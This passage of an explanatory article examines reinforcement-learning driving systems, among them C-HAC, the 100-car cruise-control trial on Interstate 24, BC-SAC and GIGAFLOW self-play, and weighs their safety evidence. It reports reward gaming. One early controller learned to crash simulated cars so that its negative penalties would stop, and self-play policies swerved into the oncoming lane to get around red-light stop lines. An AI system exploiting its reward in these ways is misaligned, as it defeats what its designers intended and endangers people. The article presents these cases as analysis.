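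The comparison also favours the learned policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 20 actions are all truly worth 10 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 11.9 on average. The bootstrap does not remove this bias, since all its datasets come from the same drives.

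Unrepresentative data are a more serious problem. In the left-turn example, suppose that the shorter gap leads to a crash once in 10,000 turns and that a crash reduces the reward by 50,000 units. Crashes then reduce the average reward by 5 units per turn, so the learned policy's true value is 7 rather than 12, which is below the baseline's 10. But there is a 96% chance that 400 recorded turns include no crash. The bootstrap datasets then include none either, and the networks can all predict that the manoeuvre is harmless. More data would eventually correct the estimate, but only after the car had crashed.

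Designers can make the car more cautious where data are scarce. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) describes a related planner that picks the action with the best worst-case value, given its uncertainty about other road users. According to the paper, this can bring the car to a complete standstill. The planner also has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, which is difficult when the danger looks like ordinary traffic.

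Even if every estimate is correct, a car that does no worse than its baseline program may still hit cyclists if that program does. The Munich lane-change system has a fallback with a safety proof, but the Tsinghua rule takes its baseline as given. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) object to systems that simply assume a safe backup controller, and note that such a controller may not be built for freezing rain.

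The timing of the switch also matters, because a baseline that never enters a junction on a short gap in traffic may have no good action left if it regains control halfway across. Mao and colleagues deal with a similar problem by handing over control before the system reaches the edge of its safe set, which leaves time for computation and for the motors to respond. They tested this on a four-legged robot and on a cart balancing a pole, so its value for cars is unknown.

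### C-HAC: learning from a person, then alone

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents C-HAC, a system from Tianjin University that combines a human teacher with an automatic switch. C-HAC learns in two stages.

In the first stage, a person watches the car and takes over when it drives badly. The algorithm gives the person's action a value of +1 and the action the policy would have taken a value of −1. It then spreads these values to earlier states, so the policy learns to avoid those that lead to an intervention. This produces a human-guided policy without using the reward.

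In the second stage, the algorithm copies that policy and trains the copy to maximise reward. The original becomes the fallback. For each situation, a network estimates the mean return Q and standard deviation σ for the self-learning policy (r) and the human-guided policy (g). If the returns follow normal distributions, the probability that the self-learning policy does better is

P = Φ((Q_r − Q_g) / √(σ_r² + σ_g²))

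where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The self-learning policy acts only if P exceeds 1 − δ, and Li and his co-authors set δ to 0.15. For example, if Q_r = 12, Q_g = 10 and both standard deviations are 2, P is 76% and the human-guided policy drives. If both standard deviations are 1, P is 92% and the self-learning policy drives.

This rule resembles the Tsinghua rule, but its σ measures how much the return varies from one drive to another, while the disagreement among the Tsinghua networks reflects a lack of data. Ten uneventful drives with similar returns can give a small σ, although ten drives are almost no evidence about rare crashes. C-HAC can therefore compute high confidence in a situation where it has little data.

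Li and his co-authors also offer a theorem on the performance J of the combined policy b:

J(b) ≥ J(g) − (1 − β) √2 σ_max Φ⁻¹(δ) / (1 − γ)

Here β is a weighted measure of how often the human-guided policy acts, and σ_max is any upper limit on the standard deviations. With δ = 0.15, Φ⁻¹(δ) is −1.04, so the guaranteed improvement is proportional to σ_max. The bound as printed cannot be right, because if 5 is a valid upper limit, then so is 5,000, which would make the guaranteed improvement a thousand times larger. The proof replaces the actual standard deviations with their upper limit at a step where only a lower limit would be valid.

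Even so, the simulations show a benefit. Li and his co-authors ran them in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with junctions, roundabouts, moving traffic and obstacles. The table compares C-HAC with its first stage alone and with the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on.

| Method | Crashes in training | Goal reached in tests | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7,440 | 77% | 0.47 |
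| Human-guided stage alone | 32 | 83% | 0.31 |
| C-HAC, both stages | 176 | 91% | 0.16 |

The second stage halved the crash rate, but the car crashed about 140 more times while learning. The test reward also fell by about 20% when self-learning began, which a working no-worse guarantee should have prevented. The reward fell by about 50% when the switch compared only average returns and by about 70% with no switch, so the confidence threshold reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

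### Road tests and crash risk

The Tianjin team then trained a real vehicle on campus roads among pedestrians, bicycles and cars, with a person who could override it at any time. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, which is 2.8 hours, although the paper gives roughly two. Afterwards, the vehicle completed the training route, where it stopped for a crossing pedestrian. On a route it had not trained on, it drove around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction.

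These runs show that the policy can handle real sensors and real traffic, but not how often it would crash. Li and colleagues do not report the distance driven or the number of interventions and crashes. Even if one fixed policy had driven for 2.8 hours without a crash, its true rate could still be about one crash per hour.

The Olympic demonstration was also far too small to show that a car is no worse than human drivers. The Games lasted 17 days, so a single car driving day and night at 40 km/h would have covered about 16,000 km. Waymo uses a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for comparison. To show that it is no worse than that, a car would need to drive about 1.3 million km without an injury crash, nearly 80 times as far.

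## One hundred cars with learned cruise control on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called the CIRCLES Consortium drove 100 cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Each car had a person at the wheel, but a computer controlled its speed. The researchers wanted to know whether a few such cars could smooth the traffic around them and save fuel for everyone. The Nissan Rogues in the fleet ran a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy had no safety guarantee, so safety depended on Nissan's factory cruise control and on the drivers.

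*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the learned policy and says that it ran on 100 Nissans. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes the whole test and gives the fleet as 100 cars of three makes, including Toyotas and Cadillacs, so the learned policy probably ran on somewhat fewer than 100 cars.

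### Stop-and-go waves

A stop-and-go wave is a traffic jam that forms without an accident or a closed lane. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes a little harder, and each driver behind brakes harder still until somebody stops. The jam then moves backwards along the road as cars leave it at the front and join it at the back. Every driver who passes through it brakes and accelerates again, which wastes fuel.

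The team's simulated human drivers reproduce this effect. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people drive behind another car. A driver at speed v, with a gap s to a car ahead at speed v_l, accelerates at

1.3 × [1 − (v/35)⁴ − (s*/s)²] m/s², where s* = 2 + 1.24v + v(v − v_l)/3.22

Here s* is the gap the driver wants, which is 2 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.24 seconds, and more if the car is closing on the one ahead. Jang and colleagues chose these values so that waves grow. In traffic moving at 10 metres per second, a gentle rise and fall in speed that repeats every 40 seconds grows by about 1% with each car it passes. It is 26% larger after 24 cars and 2.6 times as large after 100.

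A controlled car can interrupt this growth by leaving a larger gap. When the car ahead slows down, the controlled car lets the gap shrink and hardly brakes, so the drivers behind it have less to react to. In an earlier experiment, people drove around a circular track until waves formed, then a hand-designed controller took over one of the cars. According to Jang and colleagues, that single car reduced the variance of speed by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. Smoothing traffic is harder on a motorway, because it has several lanes and other drivers can move into the gap.

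### A one-lane simulator built on recorded drives

The team first collected data by driving an instrumented car along a 14.5-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24, recording its speed, acceleration, the gap to the car in front and that car's speed. In the simulator, the lead vehicle in a single lane repeats one of these recorded drives and the vehicles behind it react. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a typical training run with one learned car followed by 24 simulated human drivers. Training used random 50-second pieces of only four recorded drives, all with traffic waves, to avoid training the policy on empty roads where it had nothing to smooth.

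This avoids the main weakness of log replay, because only the leading vehicle follows a recording, and the vehicles behind it would rarely have affected how it drove. The simulator is also fast and doesn't need a careful reconstruction of the whole motorway. Its weakness is that it has only one lane, so the team added a data-based model of lane changes to check that the policies could cope with cars cutting in and leaving.

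The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps:

1. The current policy drives in the simulator, and the algorithm records each state, action and reward.
2. For each action, the algorithm estimates the advantage A, which is how much more reward followed than the policy would normally expect from that state.
3. It adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
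4. It discards the recorded drives and starts again with the new policy.

In step 3, the algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a successful action 10% of the time. Raising the probability to 12% improves the score, but raising it further gains nothing. The limit is useful because the recorded drives show how good the old policy's actions were, and they become a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot. It does not make the policy safe, since PPO maximises whatever reward the designer writes down.

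### The policy that crashed to avoid penalties

The team developed two kinds of policy. One commands an acceleration directly, and the other sets the target speed and following gap of the car's own cruise control. The Nissans used the cruise-control version. The reward for the acceleration version shows what the designers had to balance:

r = −c₁ (average fuel use) − c₂ (acceleration)² − c₃ [gap outside the permitted range] − c₄ (gap / speed)

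The fuel term covers the learned car and the human-driven cars behind it. The third term is a fixed penalty that applies only when the gap is too small or too large, and the last term applies only if the car is moving and the gap exceeds 10 metres. Jang and colleagues note that without some penalty for large gaps, the policy that uses the least energy would stop the car on the motorway.

Another problem is that every term in this reward is zero or negative, so a crash that ends the simulation also ends the penalties. The first of the team's five controller versions learned to exploit this by crashing simulated cars. Suppose the penalties average 1 per step and a run lasts 500 steps. A car that drives to the end scores −500, while one that crashes at step 20 scores −20, so PPO would favour crashing early. In the earlier lorry example, a crash instead made the car lose future reward.

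Changing the reward and the horizon, the length of time over which the policy collects reward, ended this behaviour. A penalty for crashing works only if it is larger than the total negative reward the car would receive by driving on. In the example, a penalty of 300 is too small over 500 steps, because a crash at step 20 avoids 480 steps of negative reward. It is large enough over 200 steps, because the crash then avoids only 180. A reward that is positive while the car drives, such as miles per gallon, on which the team also based its reward, removes the incentive to crash. If the car earns 1 per step, a crash at step 20 of 500 loses it 480. A longer horizon therefore makes crashing more attractive when the reward is negative and less attractive when it is positive.

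The simulated crashes harmed nobody and were easy to notice. A subtler flaw of the same kind, such as a policy that follows slightly too closely because large gaps reduce its reward, would be harder to find.

The version that drove on Interstate 24 combined two learned policies, one for low speeds and one for high speeds. The table shows why, by giving the reduction in fuel used per mile in three simulated scenarios in which 4% of the cars used learned cruise control. The reductions are calculated from the fuel economies that Jang and colleagues report for one version of the system.

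| Simulated traffic | Low-speed policy | High-speed policy | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow traffic at a bottleneck | 6.7% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Stop-and-go waves | 18.5% | −1.4% | 17.5% |
| Free-flowing traffic | 25.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low-speed policy saved the most fuel in every scenario, but in free-flowing traffic it did so by slowing everyone down by 28%. The combined version drove like the high-speed policy there, so it kept traffic at its normal speed and saved no fuel.

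### The failsafe

For the acceleration policy, the team added a simple safety filter to the simulator. The filter calculates the time to collision, which is the time until two cars would touch if both kept their present speeds. This time is h/v_diff, where h is the gap between the cars and v_diff is their closing speed. If it falls to 6 seconds or less, the filter overrides the network and brakes at 3 m/s².

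An ordinary time to collision has an obvious flaw. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, even if they are only 1 metre apart. The team therefore exaggerated the speed v of the following car:

v_diff = v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_l

When both cars are driving at 30 metres per second, the formula treats the following car as if it were going 30 × 34/30 + 1 = 35 metres per second. The closing speed is then 5 metres per second, and the failsafe brakes whenever the gap is 6 × 5 = 30 metres or less, which is one second of driving. Jang and colleagues say they chose the coefficients empirically to give a reasonable gap in cases like this one.

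When both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the failsafe can prevent a collision only if the car in front brakes at no more than 3.75 m/s². In a hard emergency stop at 8 m/s², the car in front stops in 56 metres. The following car, braking at 3 m/s², needs 150 metres but has only 86, so it hits the car in front after about 3.5 seconds. The Munich filter would allow an even smaller gap at these speeds, 9.6 metres, but it assumes that its own car can brake as hard as the one ahead.

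Lee and colleagues describe a hand-designed controller for cars that accept acceleration commands, as the Toyotas did, and its safety component does use stopping distances. It limits the car to the speed

√(2b (h − s₀ + v_l²/(2b_l)))

where b and b_l are the hardest braking possible for the car itself and for the one ahead, and s₀ is a safety margin. With b = 3, b_l = 8 and no margin, a car 30 metres behind another at 30 metres per second would have to slow to 22.7 metres per second. The controller also calculates an acceleration for reaching the target speed and another for anticipating the car ahead, and always applies the lowest of the three, so the safety component can overrule the others.

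The simulator's failsafe mainly served to improve training. The reward penalised the policy whenever the failsafe stepped in, to discourage the policy from relying on it. The Munich policies, which had no such penalty, came to depend on their filter. On the road, Jang and colleagues relied on the safety systems already in the cars.

### Commands to the factory cruise control

The Nissans had adaptive cruise control, a common feature that holds the driver's chosen speed and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind any vehicle in front. The learned policy chose the speed and gap settings, which the driver normally chooses with buttons. A small computer under the bonnet passed these choices to the car.

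The team chose this arrangement for practical reasons. Most of the cars had to go back to their manufacturers, so the team could make only small, reversible changes. Carmakers also keep parts of their systems secret, and on some models the researchers could not read the radar's measurements. The arrangement also had a large safety benefit. If the network set the speed to 70 mph behind a car doing 40, the cruise control would still limit the car's speed, because the speed setting is only an upper limit when there is traffic ahead. At worst, the network could choose a poor speed or one of the gaps that Nissan already offers drivers.

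After complaints from test drivers, the team also limited how quickly the speed setting could change. It had to be no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. At 50 mph, for example, a network output of 25 became a setting of 35, and an output of 70 became 55. The network could never stop the car, because the setting could not go below 20 mph. In a jam, the factory system had to stop the car behind the one in front, and if its radar missed an obstacle on a clear road, the driver had to stop the car.

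The drivers also steered, because cruise control only controls speed. The team cleared 308 of the 702 people who answered the recruitment call, and 170 attended an in-person training session. That was enough to keep up to 100 cars on the road at a time. The team assigned each driver a lane and one of two routes of about 7 miles each way, and most drove between 6:30 and 9:30 in the morning.

The design resembles the cars in the previous section that hand over to a trusted driver, but here the trusted systems always stayed in control and the learned policy only adjusted their settings. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can keep a car safe, but a good example of how to put an unproven policy on a public road with little danger.

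### Five days in traffic

The policy also received information about traffic beyond the driver's view. A central server called the speed planner combined reports from the test cars with data from the commercial traffic service INRIX and calculated target speeds for each part of the road. The commercial data were about three minutes old and covered sections of roughly half a mile. A wave moving backwards at a typical 15 km/h travels about 750 metres in three minutes, so the planner had to predict where the wave had gone.

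The experiment ran from 14 to 18 November, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). Each day, most of the fleet ran one version of the system while a few cars tested changes for the next day. The table summarises the schedule and faults that Jang and colleagues list.

| Day | Main fleet | Test group | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
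| Monday | 80+ Nissans on ordinary cruise control | 5 with the learned policy | Slow response to commands; no useful data from the speed planner; unreliable detection of direction; speed setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 with the learned policy | None listed |
| Wednesday | 80+ with the learned policy | 10 with the learned policy | Some eastbound places identified as westbound; planner server offline for about 10 minutes |
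| Thursday | 80+ with the learned policy | 10 with the learned policy | Planner server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 with the learned policy | None | None listed |

The main fleet was meant to use the learned policy only on the westbound side, where the morning jams form. The software first decided that a car was heading west if its latitude had increased since the last reading. In stationary traffic the latitude hardly changes, so small errors in the satellite position could make it appear to decrease, which switched the policy off in the jams it was built for. The team replaced this rule with one that compared the car's position with a map of the road and decided the direction by a vote over the ten most recent readings.

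The server failed on Thursday because one of its database queries needed rapidly growing computation. On Friday, the team ran the query at intervals and stored the answer for all the cars, which made responses more than 100 times as fast.

Jang and colleagues attribute none of these faults to the learned network, but they give no cause for the 59 mph setting. That fault sounds the most alarming because a stationary car set to 59 mph will accelerate as soon as the road ahead seems clear, although the factory system would still have kept its distance from any car it detected. The speed limits described above would give a stationary car a setting of 20 mph. The team changed its limiting software on Tuesday.

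The faults show how little of such a system the training covers. In the simulator, the planner always responds and the car's direction of travel is always known. The simulator for the acceleration policy also assumed that the car would respond to commands instantly, so the delay in the real car is a good example of the simulation-to-reality gap.

### Fuel savings in simulation and on the road

The US Department of Energy provided $3.5 million for the project and lists its aim as energy savings of at least 10% in stop-and-go traffic. Jang and colleagues simulated congested traffic using real data from Interstate 24. With learned cruise control in 4% of the cars, miles per gallon rose by 9.1%, equivalent to burning 8.3% less fuel. The saving depends heavily on the traffic, as the earlier table shows, and is small on days with few stop-and-go waves.

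276 cameras filmed every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the motorway. Computer vision turned the week's video into about 3 million trajectories, averaging 311 metres each. The team then estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed, acceleration and the slope of the road, rather than measuring it directly.

Because nobody can observe how the same traffic would have behaved without the controlled cars, the team grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest car with the system switched on, using data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m. Speed variation and average fuel use were lowest close behind a controlled car and rose steadily with distance. For Friday's slower traffic, the team also fitted a bell-shaped distribution to speeds and accelerations. The determinant of its covariance matrix, a measure of spread, was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled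 car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area the distribution covers is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller for the closer group.

Successful smoothing would produce these results, but some of the apparent fuel saving may reflect slower driving. Average speed was also lower close behind the controlled cars, and the analysis reports fuel use per unit of time. A car that travels 10% slower and burns 10% less fuel per second uses the same amount per mile.

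The controlled cars were also spread unevenly through the traffic. They kept to certain lanes and were most active at the busiest times, so vehicles near them may have been in different traffic conditions from vehicles far away. The amount of data does not solve this problem, because although each distance group contains over 2.5 million data points, a single trajectory supplies about 440 of them, and all come from the same three mornings.

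Comparing whole days does not help much either. Jang and colleagues use Tuesday as a day without controlled cars. Speeds that day formed two clusters, at about 10 and 30 metres per second, as expected from stop-and-go waves, and on Friday the clusters were much less distinct. But the weather on Tuesday was bad, the schedule shows that eight cars ran the learned policy that day, and traffic varies from day to day. The team says that comparing days does not seem a viable way to measure the fuel savings, and calls its findings preliminary. Any estimate of fuel saved on the road that relies on these comparisons has the same weaknesses, even if it is higher than the simulated 9%.

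A stronger design would have switched the policy on and off at random in short blocks, such as half an hour, and compared the blocks. But three mornings would have given only a few blocks, so the test would have had to last longer.

It is also unclear how much of any benefit came from learning. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents evidence that, in the same test, one car with a hand-designed controller damped a wave in dense traffic.

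Later work on the same road leaves the question open. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of morning traffic in 2024 to study how much smoothing could reduce emissions, but it does not evaluate the 2022 cars. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) concerns a different learned system, which changes the speed limit for all drivers.

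### Crashes and takeovers

Jang and colleagues describe extensive simulation and test drives before the experiment, but they don't say how many crashes, near misses or driver takeovers occurred. The lack of a reported crash is weak evidence of safety because the whole fleet drove only 22,752 miles during the week, some of them on ordinary cruise control. At the rate Waymo uses for comparison, human drivers would average 0.09 injury crashes over that distance. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 42% chance of completing the week without an injury crash.

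A count of takeovers would have been more informative than a count of crashes, because takeovers are much more common. Researchers would still have had to separate takeovers prompted by danger from those prompted by impatience with a large gap. The camera data could also help show whether the controlled cars created risks for other people. Large gaps encourage drivers to cut in, and a car that slows down earlier than expected may surprise the driver behind. The published analysis covers speed, acceleration and fuel, but does not measure these risks.

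## Driving policies trained in large traffic simulations

The learned cruise control on Interstate 24 only chose a speed and a gap, and its training used pieces of four recorded drives. A policy that drives through a city also has to steer, turn across traffic and watch for pedestrians, so it needs far more experience than anyone could safely collect by trial and error on real roads. Researchers get this experience from simulated traffic in two ways. One method trains a policy to imitate recorded human drivers, then uses reinforcement learning to correct it in difficult scenes. The other fills simulated towns with copies of the policy, which learn by driving among one another without any human example. Neither method guarantees safety, so the evidence for both comes from how often their policies fail in tests.

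### Imitation corrected by rewards

The simplest way to copy drivers is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to give a high probability to the action the human took in each recorded state. It needs no reward, and the resulting policy drives much like a person. But recordings contain few near-crashes, so the policy has little to copy in the most dangerous situations. Its small errors also lead it into states that no recorded driver was in, where it makes larger errors. Training doesn't penalise collisions specifically, so a steering error that scrapes a parked car counts no more than an equally large one on an empty road.

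Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added a reward to correct this. Their method, BC-SAC, came mainly from Waymo and Google researchers. It maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the usual expected reward from the policy's own driving in simulation. The second is the behaviour-cloning score on the human recordings, with a weight λ that the designer fixes in advance. Because imitation already teaches ordinary driving, the reward only penalises the car for coming within 1 metre of another vehicle or the road edge. The penalty grows as the car gets closer. At half a metre from a parked van, for example, the reward is −0.5.

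The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco, cut into 10-second scenes. Another network estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in each scene, and the team used these estimates to pick the hardest scenes. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10%. A failure is any scene in which the car touches something or leaves the road.

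| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods, but over all scenes it did no better. It also covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, so some of its safety may have come from driving slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car travel much farther without failing much more often.

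### What log replay misses

A failure in 2.8% of 10-second scenes is about one every six minutes, which is too often for any company to put the car on the road. Part of this figure is due to the tests' use of log replay, in which other road users cannot react. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of BC-SAC into types, and in 15 of them a recorded vehicle ran into the car because the car was not where the original driver had been. This happened in only 6 of 40 failures of the better imitation method, which stays closer to the recording. In such collisions, a real driver would often have braked. Log replay therefore penalises any policy that drives differently from the original driver, even one that drives more carefully.

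Replaying recorded traffic can also make a dangerous maneuver look safe. For example, the policy might turn left in front of an oncoming car whose driver happened to slow down to look for a parking space. The car slows down in every replay, so training may reward the policy for making the turn. A replay also cannot show how people respond to the policy itself, such as whether they hesitate when it brakes unexpectedly.

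Some simulators replace the recorded cars with simulated drivers that react. Waymax runs scenes recorded by Waymo, and nuPlan uses recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Both can use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula used in the Interstate 24 simulator. These drivers brake for a car ahead but handle other conflicts badly, and the pedestrians in nuPlan still follow their recorded paths.

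Sensor errors are harder to add. Most of these simulators give the policy a list of objects with positions and speeds instead of camera images. The recorded lists contain real mistakes, such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment, but these mistakes depend on where the original car was. If the policy drives 2 metres further to the left, a parked van should hide different things, and the recording doesn't show which.

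### GIGAFLOW: learning among copies

In self-play, a method best known from board games, a program improves by playing against itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applies the method to driving. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. One policy network controls all of them, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and learns from all their experience. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days. The team estimates the cost at under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the full run.

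The training algorithm is PPO, which was also used to train the Interstate 24 policy. Most simulated driving is uneventful, so the team discarded the roughly 80% of steps in which the action turned out neither better nor worse than expected. This more than doubled the speed of training.

If every driver behaved identically, the policy would learn to cope only with drivers like itself. GIGAFLOW therefore gives each one a different size, a different response to the controls and different reward weights, which the others cannot see. The main rewards are:

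| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision at speed v, in metres per second | −(α + 0.1v), with α between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α, with α between 0 and 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −α, with α between 0 and 1 |

Smaller reward terms encourage comfort, progress and lane-keeping. A driver with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 unit for hitting someone at 10 metres per second, and can earn it back at the next waypoint. With a weight of 3, it would lose 4 units. The simulated towns therefore contain both reckless and careful drivers. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

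Discounting future rewards can make running a red light worth more than waiting. Suppose a driver has stopped at a red light just before its destination, and its penalty for crossing the line is 0.1. Driving on at once earns 0.9, the reward of 1 for arriving minus the penalty. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so arriving after a 10-second wait is still worth 0.97, and waiting is better. After a one-minute wait, arriving is worth only 0.82, so the driver gains by running the light. The team therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. In tests, the policy usually waited at longer lights too. The team's explanation is that the policy reacts only to the present situation.

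### Results on three test suites

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three public test suites and compared it with the best earlier system on each. Developers had trained or designed most of these earlier systems for a single suite. All scores are out of 100. The Waymax suite has no overall score, so the team devised one.

| Test suite | Content | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier system |
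|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1 to 3 km in artificial towns | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 1,118 short recorded scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 44,097 recorded scenes of 8 seconds | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The policy's nuPlan and Waymax results are more impressive than its CARLA results because it was trained without real street maps or human drivers. Its training maps were distorted versions of CARLA's, so the CARLA roads were more like those it had trained on.

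The team watched every collision and found that 9 of the 15 in nuPlan came from faulty recordings, such as a vehicle that appeared inside the car. In 4 more, pedestrians who could not react walked into the car, and in the last 2, other vehicles ran red lights. There were 187 collisions in Waymax. The team attributed 56% to the simulated drivers and 42% to scenes that began with two objects already overlapping. It attributed the remaining 5 to the policy, which could have avoided them.

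The developers made these judgements about their own system, although they published videos of the collisions. The test suites do seem to be near the limit of what they can measure. Waymax counts a collision in 0.6% of scenes when it replays the original human drives, compared with 0.4% for GIGAFLOW, and the recorded cars surely did not crash that often.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

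In another test, 50 copies of the trained policy drove together in each simulated world. On average, a car covered more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit something or left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give two human figures for comparison. US drivers average 829,000 km per police-reported crash, which would make the policy nearly four times as safe. Drivers in San Francisco have as many as one crash per 24,800 km, which would make it about 120 times as safe. The human figures differ so much because they count different crashes on different roads.

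The definition of an incident is strict and includes light contacts that nobody would report to the police. But the driving conditions were much easier than on a real road. The team removed the random variation in how the vehicles responded, used regular traffic-light cycles and made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side. It also gave every driver the maximum penalty for a collision, so each car met only cars driven by the same policy with the same cautious setting.

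Cautious neighbours prevent many crashes, but Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that one driver's caution made little difference when the other driver in a pair was careless. They trained a similar system with random collision penalties. Vehicles with penalties in the lowest tenth were involved in 49% of collisions, although fewer than a fifth of all pairs of vehicles included one.

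Dangers that the simulator leaves out matter even more. If they are independent of the simulated ones, the crash rates add, and the average distance D between crashes on the road is given by

1/D = 1/D_simulated + 1/D_missing

Suppose a crash happens once every 100,000 km because the sensors miss a pedestrian or a vehicle. If D_simulated is 3 million km, D is 97,000 km. Increasing D_simulated tenfold through better driving would raise D only to 99,700 km. More simulated driving makes the estimate of D_simulated more precise but doesn't help estimate D_missing.

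The Waymax test gives some idea of the effect of unfamiliar traffic. Its scenes total 98 hours, so the five avoidable collisions amount to about one per 20 hours, compared with one incident of any kind per 153,000 hours in self-play. Short scenes full of merges and turns are harder than average driving, and simulated drivers contributed to some of the five collisions. Still, the gap is so large that the self-play figure must mainly reflect how well copies of the policy drive among themselves.

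### Traffic rules and human habits

Two copies of a policy can avoid crashing at a junction by following any shared rule, even one that people don't use. Sisask and colleagues, who hope to run their policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, staged 63 meetings between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No vehicles collided, but in 59% of cases the vehicle on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one case. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, so this arrangement would not work in real traffic.

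The reward included nothing about giving way at stop lines or to pedestrians. In 15% of scenes where a pedestrian was already walking over a crossing, the policy drove across in front of them. The penalty for running red lights applied only to the stop line in the car's own lane, so the car sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the researchers had different rules for cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed.

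The Tartu policies scored about 30 on the main CARLA test, where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the better of the two policies had only 57 years of simulated experience, so these results do not show that self-play fails at full scale. GIGAFLOW ran few red lights in CARLA, though its penalty for running them seems to have been similar to that of the Tartu policies, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain why.

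Self-play and training on human driving are becoming more alike, as several groups are now adding human driving back in. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards self-play policies for acting like a model trained on human drivers, because they may otherwise behave in ways people cannot predict. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combine self-play with a small number of human examples in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

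*TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW's artificial maps and its use of the same kind of motion for every road user. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained with up to ten copies of itself had twice as many training updates as one that was the only learner in its traffic, but did only about as well. The scale and variety of GIGAFLOW's traffic may therefore matter more than self-play itself. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to add the missing perception by training on simulated camera images.

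### Predicting the next violation

In all these systems, the policy has to work out for itself which situations lead to a crash. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, give it a forecast. A second network looks at the present state and estimates how many steps remain before the car crashes or leaves the road:

1. The policy drives through a scene, and the program records every crash and every departure from the road.
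2. The program works backwards and labels each state with the number of steps to the next such event, up to a limit of 60.
3. The second network learns to predict these labels as probabilities for 30 ranges of two steps each.
4. The policy receives the probabilities as extra inputs, next to its sensor readings.

If the car crashes at step 100, for example, the state at step 90 gets the label 10, and the state at step 30 gets 60. The forecast describes what will probably happen if the policy keeps driving as it does now. A safe set instead contains the states from which the car could still avoid a crash by driving well.

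Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the forecast to five constrained reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained each policy on 5,000 scenes from either Waymo or nuPlan data, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, and tested it on 1,000 new scenes from the same source and 1,000 from the other. The table shows the average cost per scene without and with the forecast. Crashing or leaving the road adds 2 to the cost.

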